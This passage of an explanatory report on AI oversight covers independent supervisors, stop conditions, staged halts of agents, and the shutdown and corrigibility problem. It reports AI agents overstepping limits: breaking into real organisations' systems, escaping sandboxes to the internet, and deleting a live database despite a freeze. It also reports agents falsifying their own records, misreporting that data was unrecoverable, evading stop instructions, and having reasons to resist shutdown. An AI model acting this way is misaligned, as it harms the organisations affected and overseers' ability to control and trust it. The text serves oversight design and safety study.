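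Preparing evidence for outside reviewers can help an organisation find its own mistakes, even before the reviewers read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer, and found a fourth incident in them.

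### A supervisor with the power to act

None of these evaluators can stop a company from training or releasing a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would replace them with a *supervisor*, an independent team that has the same access as an employee, its own funding and the authority to halt certain actions.

The participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would administer, so no laboratory could punish its supervisor by withholding a fee. The person with stop authority would not report to the laboratory's chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss that person.

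The supervisor could halt only the actions on a short, published list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three such actions: starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment).

Most disputes would end well before a stop, because everyone knows in advance how a concern escalates, which gives managers good reason to take the first letter seriously. Suppose a laboratory plans to let its agents use the open internet on Friday, but the supervisor finds on Monday that nobody has reviewed a recent escape attempt. The supervisor first writes to a named senior manager, who must answer by Tuesday evening. If the answer is poor, the concern goes to the board, which has until Thursday, and then to the independent body. If time runs out,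 the supervisor can impose a short emergency stop. Only the independent body can extend the stop, and the laboratory has a right to a fast appeal.

Unlike the current pilots, the proposal requires the laboratory to publish a governance map showing who can overrule each decision. This advantage doesn't depend on the stop, and a laboratory could publish the map immediately, without waiting for competitors or legislation. The supervisor would need at least a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that it would eventually need a law.

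### Money, careers and expertise

Good experimental evidence supports changing how auditors are paid. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

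The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the common fund achieved by itself. The researchers could also check an auditor's honesty by measuring the same chimney again. As Cotra points out, no equivalent measurement can show whether an AI model would undermine human control, so a supervisor's mistakes would be much harder to detect.

A common fund can also fail if it has only a few contributors. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's income. A Senate investigation later found that the regulator had identified more than 500 serious problems at the bank over five years without forcing it to correct them. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

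If five AI laboratories contributed equally, each would supply 20% of the supervisor's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual's. With a £50 million fund, a laboratory could threaten to withdraw £10 million a year. Requiring several years' payments in advance would weaken that threat. Rosenbacke and colleagues also mention a United Nations panel's idea of letting AI companies buy oversight from private supervisors licensed by governments. That could put those supervisors in Andersen's position unless someone other than the companies assigned them, as in Gujarat.

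A supervisor with secure funding could still become too sympathetic to the laboratory. People who understand frontier models have often worked for an AI company or hope to, and may have friends there. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, declarations of interest and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor and the laboratory. These rules should help, but a long waiting period may put off the most qualified candidates, whom the laboratories can pay far more.

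Expertise may be harder to secure than money. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A team of six could read only a tiny fraction of those, so a supervisor would have to search them with AI, quite possibly the laboratory's own, and would need the laboratory's engineers to explain what the records mean. Boeing's regulators had strong legal powers, but their power to stop the system was of limited use when they didn't know it had changed.

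### Lessons from bank supervision

Amodei takes bank supervision as a model and points to supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the same model, but reply that working inside the bank matters much less than independent pay, a known series of escalating steps and the power to act. A bank supervisor can begin with a letter and, if necessary, then freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw a licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues seem to have the better reading, since Enron's auditors had plenty of access and still failed as a check.

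The analogy with bank supervision is weaker when the supervisor's power comes from a contract, because a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision also began by agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house to settle payments among themselves. It examined members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed.

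A bank needed the clearing house to do business, so expulsion hurt it, but an AI laboratory could leave a supervision agreement and go on training models the next day. The agreement would have comparable force only if a laboratory that left also lost something it needed, such as insurance, cloud computing or customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this, but nobody has yet persuaded the insurers, cloud providers and customers to take part.

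Legal powers may not be enough either. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them involving high or critical risks. It also opened enforcement proceedings. The bank's problems continued, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS over a weekend.

FINMA never used its most drastic power, which was to withdraw the bank's licence. One explanation is that doing this to a large international bank could have caused the crisis FINMA was trying to prevent. It also lacked some milder powers that might have been easier to use. Afterwards it asked for the power to impose fines and for a regime like the British one, which ties responsibilities to named senior managers.

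The AI supervisor's proposed powers may be easier to use, because delaying a training run or a release would be expensive but wouldn't close the laboratory. The supervisor might still hesitate, since the cost of a stop is immediate and the harm it prevents is uncertain. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have supervisors record their decisions *not* to act, so that someone else can review them. Under this proposal, FINMA would have had to explain, after each failed intervention at Credit Suisse, why it expected the next one to work.

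## Limits and stop conditions set in advance

A *stop condition* is an observable event or threshold, written down beforehand, that requires a halt. Deciding in advance helps because a supervisor who has to make the decision during a crisis will often hesitate.

### A missing stop: Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, switched on new trading software, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server ran an obsolete program, which kept sending orders to the market because it couldn't detect that it had already filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

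In a 2013 order, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, described the missing safeguards. Before trading opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected the limit to software that could block an order. When engineers noticed the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

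Knight had a warning signal and a limit, but nobody was required to act on the signal, and exceeding the limit had no effect.

### The parts of a stop condition

A stop condition that works has six parts, shown here for the payment agent.

| Part | Entry for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Signal | Payments to accounts added in the past month |
| Who measures it | The security team, whose software reads the bank's own list every four minutes instead of every hour |
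| Threshold | More than twenty such payments in a day |
| Deadline | Ten minutes to show that the alarm is false; otherwise the agent halts |
| Stop authority | Dina Farouk, or a named deputy when she is off duty |
| Restart | Someone has found the cause and tested the correction, and Ruth Hallam has signed |

The deadline determines what happens when nobody is sure. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the most severe alerts page researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they had to prove that something was wrong before pausing, the activity would continue while they were unsure.

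The restart rule prevents a halt from becoming just a short interruption. Raftari would allow a restart only after the company has dealt with the cause of the failure and the new controls have held up in a supervised test where someone tries to break them. If the agent paid a fraudster whose account was on the approved list, for example, the company has to delete the account and find out how it got onto the list.

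### Why people write the rule beforehand

Stock exchanges have used this approach since 1988. The previous October, the Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6% in a day, and American exchanges responded with *circuit breakers*, which stop all trading after a large fall. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Falls of 7% or 13% don't stop trading in the last 35 minutes of the day. Because the limits are set in advance, nobody has to judge during a panic whether it is justified. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

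A stop rule set in advance can still be a bad rule. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later the circuit breakers closed it within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the scheme. The small gap between the thresholds was probably part of the problem, because after a 5% fall traders had a reason to sell before the market closed.

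Clinical trials give another reason to set stop conditions in advance. Suppose researchers test a useless drug and will announce success if the result would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If they look at the data once, they have a 5% chance of wrongly announcing success. If they look five times as the data accumulate and stop at the first success, the chance rises to about 14%. Researchers therefore set stricter thresholds before the trial starts. Under a common scheme that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, a trial with five looks stops at the first only if the result would arise by chance less than about five times in a million. The threshold relaxes to about 4% by the last look.

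An independent committee usually reviews the results while a trial is running, and it can also stop the trial because of harm. In 1989, one committee stopped part of a trial of drugs that doctors were already prescribing for irregular heartbeats. Of the 730 patients taking two of the drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo.

Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on the related practice of registering a trial's criteria before it starts, because otherwise "the pass mark moves to wherever the result landed". Hallam would be similarly tempted to fit her threshold to the result if she chose it when the count had already reached 23 and a halt would cost her a bonus.

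### How much happens before a halt

A simple formula gives the damage an agent can do before a stop takes effect:

actions before a halt = rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time)

Suppose a fault causes the payment agent to make 50 payments a minute. The software takes four minutes to detect the fault, the person on call takes ten minutes to decide, and the halt takes one minute. By then the agent has made 50 × (4 + 10 + 1) = 750 payments, more than it normally makes in a day.

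| Arrangement | Calculation | Payments before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 50 × (4 + 10 + 1) | 750 |
| Hourly checks, at worst | 50 × (60 + 10 + 1) | 3,550 |
| Checks every minute | 50 × (1 + 10 + 1) | 600 |
| Automatic decision | 50 × (4 + 0 + 1) | 250 |
| Limit of two payments a minute | 2 × (4 + 10 + 1) | 30 |

The rate limit helps most, and it works before anyone notices a problem. It would also barely slow normal work, since 600 payments in an eight-hour day averages only 1.25 a minute.

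Some harm happens too quickly for any halt to prevent. Raftari recommends measuring the shortest time in which an agent could cause harm and comparing it with how long an alert and a stop take under a realistic workload. A bank transfer may settle within seconds, so even the fastest halt in the table comes too late to stop the first bad payment. Where one action could do serious damage, software has to hold that action until a person or a program has checked it.

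OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. Responders then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In November OpenAI added a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The whole process could take about an hour, nearly all of it spent on detecting and deciding. At 50 actions a minute, an agent could take about 3,000 actions in that time.

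If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, without a human decision. OpenAI hopes eventually to do the same for all severe problems.

### The cost of false alarms

Automatic halts are harder to justify when the alarms are often wrong. The payment agent might take 10,000 actions a day to handle 600 invoices, counting every document it reads and every email it sends. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of these actions, it raises 100 false alarms a day. The clerk would need more than eight hours to investigate them at five minutes each. If each false alarm halted the agent for 15 minutes, the halts would total 25 hours a day.

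Real problems would also be hard to find among so many alarms. If ten of the 10,000 actions are dangerous and the monitor catches nine, only nine of about 109 alarms are real.

A second, more careful check of the flagged actions can reduce false alarms. If it dismisses 95 of the 100 false alarms and keeps eight of the nine real ones, the clerk has 13 alarms to investigate, eight of them real. In OpenAI's version of this design, simple detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators that need more computing power. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

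Raftari proposes two thresholds for the probability that an agent will soon cross a boundary. Software estimates this probability from signs such as repeated failure at a task, unexpected contact with outside systems, and gaps in the monitoring. Above the lower threshold, the agent pauses while someone independent reviews the evidence. Above the higher one, the software blocks the action and ends all related runs. The company sets both thresholds before the agent starts, and tests how often they cause needless stops or miss real trouble.

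An owner can roughly estimate a threshold from the costs. If a halt costs c and prevents a loss of b when something is wrong, halting is worthwhile when the probability of trouble exceeds c / b. A weekend's halt costs Hallam's company £5,000 in late fees and could prevent a £200,000 fraud, so the company should halt the agent if the chance of fraud is above 2.5%. At that level, 39 out of 40 halts would be unnecessary, so an owner who judges a stop condition by how often its halts were necessary will set the threshold much too high. The calculation assumes that a halt prevents the whole loss and that someone can estimate the probability, which is often the harder part.

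### The action envelope

A company can avoid many halts by limiting what the agent may do in the first place. The action envelope in Hallam's authorisation record does this, but she still needs a way to decide what belongs in it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem proposes five criteria for judging an action:

- *Consequence* is how much harm the action would do if it were wrong.
- *Reversibility* is whether someone could undo it, and how quickly.
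- *Time-criticality* is high if the decision has to come faster than a competent person could review it.
- *Verifiability* is high if a check that is independent of the agent can judge the action.
- *Adversarial exposure* is high if an opponent could shape the information behind the action, or if the action affects the AI's own training data, model or checks.

These criteria determine the highest of five levels of autonomy that the action may have.

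| Level | What happens | When it is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person acts, perhaps with information from the AI | No special conditions |
| L1, advisory | The AI proposes, and a person decides and acts | Verifiability is low, and consequence or exposure is high |
| L2, approved autonomy | The AI acts once a person has approved the action | Consequence is high or reversibility is low, and there is time for a proper review |
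| L3, bounded autonomy | The AI acts within an envelope, and a person can halt it and audits a sample | There is no time for review, and reversibility or verifiability is high; or the action meets all but one of the L4 conditions |
| L4, full autonomy | The AI acts, and people find out afterwards or not at all | Reversibility and verifiability are high, and consequence and exposure are low |

A few decisions always stay with people, whatever the criteria suggest. These include changing the envelope, replacing a model and switching off a control.

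Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it limits the harm an error can do. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite a freeze on changes in its instructions. The data survived because the platform had kept a snapshot. Afterwards the vendor separated test data from live data, improved its ability to undo changes and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

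Three of the payment agent's possible actions end up at three different levels.

| Criterion | Sort the clerk's queue by due date | Pay £900 into a supplier's usual account | Pay into an account that a supplier changed yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low | Low | High, because later payments would go there too |
| Reversibility | High | Fairly high, because the company can deduct an error from the next invoice | Low, because a fraudster won't return the money |
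| Time-criticality | Low | High, at 600 payments a day | Low, because the supplier can wait a day |
| Verifiability | High | High, using the order and the warehouse's count | Low, because the company's software can't tell whose account it is |
| Adversarial exposure | Low | Moderate, because the supplier writes the invoice | High, because a fraudster may have sent the request |
| Highest level | L4 | L3 | L1 |

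The £900 payment counts as time-critical because the volume of invoices leaves the clerk 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes a minute. The changed account also meets the conditions for L2, but the stricter level seems wiser. The clerk telephones the supplier and, if satisfied, makes the payment herself.

Ghanem's criteria apply to one action at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of many small actions. A single £900 payment has a low consequence, but 750 of them come to £675,000. The envelope therefore needs limits on the total and rate of payments as well as on the size of each one. The owner also decides what counts as "low" or "high", so two companies could apply the same criteria and reach very different answers. Ghanem acknowledges this weakness.

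### Is approval too slow?

A common objection to reviewing decisions in advance is that it destroys the main advantage of using AI. Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, compares such review to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, would rely on testing before deployment, live monitoring and circuit breakers, and would keep advance human approval for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual.

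The objection is right for routine work, but an action envelope doesn't require anyone to approve every payment. Hallam decides once which payments may go out without approval, and the agent then makes them at full speed. If three suppliers a day change their bank details and each telephone call takes ten minutes, approval in advance takes half an hour a day.

Palmer's circuit breakers can't replace that half-hour. Even with an automatic decision, the agent in the earlier calculation made 250 payments before it halted. That may be tolerable if the company can recover the money, but not if it has gone to a fraudster. Palmer criticises data protection authorities for arguing that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them. Separating decisions that companies can reverse from those they can't would resolve much of this disagreement.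 The harm from delay also varies widely. A supplier whose invoice is due in a fortnight loses nothing if the clerk rings tomorrow, whereas a company under cyberattack may need its software to act within seconds.

### Thresholds that never bind

A stop condition may look strict but have no practical effect. Hallam's budget lets the agent pay out up to £300,000 a day. If the company normally pays out £80,000, a serious fault could almost quadruple daily payments without reaching the limit.

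The threshold for new accounts has a similar problem. It allows twenty payments a day of up to £5,000 each, a total of £100,000. Suppose last year's records show that the company never made more than six such payments in a day. A threshold of eight would have caused no false alarms either, and would cut the possible daily loss to £40,000. Every company can check its own records this way, and should also rehearse the stop with planted payments and time it, as Ghanem recommends.

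Thresholds also go out of date. American exchanges originally set their circuit breakers in points rather than percentages. In 1988 the first threshold, a 250-point fall in the Dow, equaled about 12%. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a fall of about 7% closed the market for the day, even though the exchanges had raised the thresholds that year. They switched to percentages in 1998.

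Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company may write its list of triggers so that none ever applies. Staff who are tired of halts could also record new accounts as "corrected" ones, which don't count towards the threshold. An agent rewarded for speed may learn to stay just inside any limit it can observe. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an outside supervisor keep the raw records, audit a sample of decisions and publish every change to how the company counts.

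### A slow stop: May to July at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had shown warning signs for weeks. By 26 May, agents that were not supposed to have internet access had reached the internet. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed such access and unauthorised communication between agents.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff fixed the faults they knew about and rebuilt the affected system, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access. The leaders handling the outage had restarted the work without understanding the cause because, as OpenAI admits, they didn't know about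 the agents' message board or the significance of their communication.

The agents then compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, after another alert, and linked the runs to Hugging Face on 20 July, 55 days after 26 May.

OpenAI had signals throughout this period, but no rule required it to stop in response to them. Raftari reaches a similar diagnosis and adds that different teams held different parts of the evidence. A stop condition could have helped because people can apply it without understanding what a signal means. If the rule had been to halt any supposedly isolated run that accessed the internet, the team in May would have had to stop the run without first working out why the access mattered.

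Better monitoring would also have helped. OpenAI already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### The build clock and the check clock

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the delay at OpenAI as something companies should measure. They propose that laboratories publish two figures for each new generation of AI. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review it defined beforehand. The review covers what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained.

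Suppose a laboratory takes eight weeks to build a new model and ten to review the previous one. If both start on the same day, the new model is ready two weeks before the review ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved questions that carry over *review debt*. Checking need not be faster than building, and a long review can still be a poor one, so they treat the comparison of build and review times as a warning. They rely on a separate rule, also published in advance, that sets what the laboratory must complete before its next major step. The rule might require it to finish certain tests, review serious incidents, and either resolve or explicitly accept each known uncertainty.

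Hallam's company could easily accumulate review debt too. Internal audit needs to investigate about 2,560 payments to measure how often the agent and its AI check fail together. At 30 a day, this takes 17 weeks. If the vendor releases a new version every eight weeks, it will release two more before audit finishes reviewing the first. Because Hallam has switched off automatic updates, she can keep the old version until the review is complete, pay for a faster review, or accept in writing that specific gaps will remain.

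Laboratories could manipulate the clocks by starting the build clock late, declaring the review finished early or defining the review too narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have an independent supervisor keep both clocks. Until such a supervisor exists, a laboratory could publish its own figures with the definitions it used. A binding pause is harder, because a laboratory that stopped alone could lose its position to competitors that didn't.

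OpenAI has accepted part of this idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration for now.

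### What would halt an AI company

Several AI developers have published conditions under which they would delay a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the right protections are in place. These commitments have become less uniform since the paper was published.

Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. *TIME* reported that the new policy still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its competitors and that the risk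 of catastrophe is significant.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model with a High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical capability, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause development once a model reaches the Critical threshold. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

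The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is mostly about release. When a model reaches a defined level of dangerous capability, the company must approve a safety case before releasing it. For some capabilities in AI research, it must also approve one before using the model widely inside the company. The first version, published in 2024, said that if a model reached a warning level too soon, Google would pause development or deployment, or add other protections, so it could choose to add protections and continue.

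These policies all have a signal and a threshold. But the companies usually measure the signal themselves, and words such as "sufficiently" give executives wide discretion over whether to stop and when to restart.

The companies can also change their thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Much of the text dated from 2023, so revising it was reasonable. Still, a company that revises a limit as its models reach it should publish the old version, the new one and the reasons for the change, so that outsiders can tell whether it has improved the limit or just removed an obstacle.

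A limit that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive pressure to weaken it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, offers a starting point for shared safety standards and supports limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people.

### Stops made in 2026

Companies did stop some work in 2026, despite the cost.

| When | Company | What it stopped | Why |
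|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access | It had discovered the Hugging Face incident |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Claude had reached real organisations' systems during tests |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The incident had exposed weak safeguards, and Astra might have reached the Critical threshold |
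| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had fallen short in alignment tests |
| October | Anthropic | Live internet access in all its internal evaluations | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites |

The August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune. It is also the clearest case of a company acting on a threshold it had already published, although the incident contributed to the decision. When OpenAI announced the pause, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that the aim is for laboratories to take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed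 period, though Axios noted that nothing guarantees they will take long enough.

Anthropic made its October decision after discovering that Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude had usually done this by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Like the other stops that followed incidents, this one appears to have been decided after the event rather than triggered by a condition written beforehand.

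GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case, because OpenAI stopped it before release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model didn't meet the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI obeyed its own stop condition, but it also set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a successor was good enough.

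## Carrying out a stop

The payment agent passes its limit for new accounts, which sets off an alarm. Nobody can show within ten minutes that the alarm is false, so Dina Farouk orders a halt. The agent has access to a bank account and an email account and has started five helpers, so switching it off takes several steps that must be done in the right order.

### From the order to the restart

Farouk first revokes the agent's permissions, especially its access to the bank. If she ended the agent's program first, the helpers could keep paying suppliers, and many systems automatically restart a program that stops unexpectedly.

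Revoking an agent's access can take time. Many online services issue temporary passes, and cancelling a password doesn't always cancel the passes already issued. If a pass lasts an hour and the agent can make two payments a minute, it could make up to 120 payments after Farouk thought she had stopped it. It is safer to block payments in the small program between the agent and the bank, since every payment has to go through it.

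She then stops the agent and its helpers and cancels any tasks they have scheduled. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, counts a system as shut down only if its sub-agents have stopped too. The agent's own list of helpers may be incomplete, so Farouk should use the computer system's list of running programs and watch the bank's list for new payments.

Next come the payments that the agent had started but not finished. Suppose there are twelve.

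| Payments | State at the halt | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Drafted but not sent | Hold them for the clerk |
| 4 | Sent to the bank but not settled | Ask the bank to cancel any that look wrong |
| 3 | Settled | Check them against deliveries and try to recover any bad ones |

The most awkward case is a payment that the agent sent but did not record before it stopped. After the restart, the invoice still looks unpaid, so the agent pays it again. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference that the bank will accept only once. The company should also update its records from the bank's list of payments before restarting anything.

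Investigators need the agent's working memory, its messages and the exact model version. Ending a program usually erases its memory, so it is better to freeze the program and copy its memory before ending it. In the July incident at OpenAI, agents falsified parts of their own records, so Farouk should also copy the bank's and the email server's records. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends audit trails that nobody can alter and a quarantine for suspect agents.

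A stop should leave the system in a *safe state*, in which it does no further harm, including from its unfinished work. Switching the agent off isn't enough, because payments it has scheduled at the bank will still go out, and suppliers with invoices due that day still need to be paid. The clerk can check about 60 invoices an hour, so she pays the most urgent ones by hand. Other agents may need a very different safe state. One that controls the cooling in a medicine warehouse should leave the temperature at the last approved setting and call a person.

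Restoring the agent has its own risks. Knight Capital's engineers increased their losses by going back to older software, which can seem like the cautious choice. A one-day halt also leaves a backlog of 600 unpaid invoices. At its limit of two payments a minute, the agent can pay 960 invoices in an eight-hour day, but 600 of those are that day's new work, so catching up takes about 1.7 days. Somebody will probably suggest raising the limit to speed this up, but the company has the least reason to trust the agent right after a stop.

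### When cutting the power is worse

Machine designers have long distinguished between kinds of stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories.

| Category | Machine | Equivalent for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | The agent and its access to the bank end at once |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | The agent takes no new invoices and finishes or cancels its current payments, then loses access |
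| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | The agent pauses but keeps its memory and access |

Cutting the power immediately can be more dangerous than keeping it on briefly. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet drops its load when it loses power. A heavy saw blade may spin for minutes without power, but its motor could brake it in seconds. The standard therefore allows either category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop, depending on the risk. It doesn't allow category 2, because that leaves the power on.

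Stopping an agent partway through a task can lose data. For example, if the agent is moving supplier records between two systems, some records may end up in neither.

The comparison has an important weakness. A controlled stop relies on the machine working properly for a little longer, which is reasonable to expect of a saw with working brakes but less so of an agent that someone is stopping because it has misbehaved. If Farouk suspects the agent, she shouldn't rely on it to cancel or complete its own payments. She can stop it immediately and have a separate, simple program handle them. This is a category 0 stop for the agent and something closer to category 1 for the payment process.

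A company will probably want more than one kind of stop. Hemingway tested four: a hard stop from outside the agent, a spending limit, a pause that a person controls, and a breaker that trips when an agent keeps repeating itself.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Sometimes the harm is done before anyone can try to stop the agent. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software firm Replit deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the agent to build an application. The deleted data included records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

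The agent then told Lemkin that there was no way to restore the data, but Lemkin tried the platform's rollback feature and recovered it.

A faster stop button would have made no difference because the data was already gone. Recovery depended entirely on an existing copy that the agent hadn't deleted. Lemkin might still have lost the data by believing what the agent told him about what was recoverable. An owner should therefore practice restoring the system before an accident and keep the backups where the agent can't reach them.

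If the company backs up its payment records every hour, restoring them could lose an hour's work, or about 75 invoices. A backup also restores only what the company holds, so it can't bring back £5,000 from a fraudster's account.

The company has to make payments reversible beforehand. For instance, it could hold every payment to a new account for 24 hours. If Farouk halted the agent during that time, she could still cancel the payment.

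### Why an optimizer may avoid being stopped

Everything so far assumes that the agent does nothing to avoid the halt. But an agent that only maximizes its score has a reason to avoid one, even if it has no survival instinct. At two o'clock, the payment agent might expect to clear another 225 invoices by five if it keeps running, and none if it is halted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to prevent its own shutdown because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

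Nate Soares and colleagues formalized the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), where they call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the four requirements they set for such an agent. First, it must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. Second, it must not manipulate or deceive them. Third, it should tend to repair safety measures that break. Fourth, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

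Rewarding the agent for shutting down can give it a reason to prevent or cause a halt, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose the agent expects 225 points if it keeps working. A reward of 100 points for shutting down gives it a reason to prevent the halt, while a reward of 400 gives it a reason to bring one about, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a correction that makes the two outcomes always worth the same to the agent. This removes the incentive to interfere, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working, repair it if it breaks, or make sure that its helpers obey it.

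An agent with the incentive these arguments identify may not act on it. Thorstad points out that an agent may have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that outweigh any benefit from staying on. In laboratory tests, some models have failed to obey instructions to stop, although clearer instructions reduced or eliminated the problem in several of them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different remedy, making the agent uncertain about what people want. In the game, the agent's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the agent off.

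Suppose the action is an unusual payment. The agent thinks it is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the clerk always knows which it is, the three options are worth

act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

defer to the clerk: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the clerk allows the good payment and blocks the bad one. The agent benefits from leaving the off switch alone because the clerk's decision whether to use it reflects information the agent lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

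Real clerks make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the payment is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

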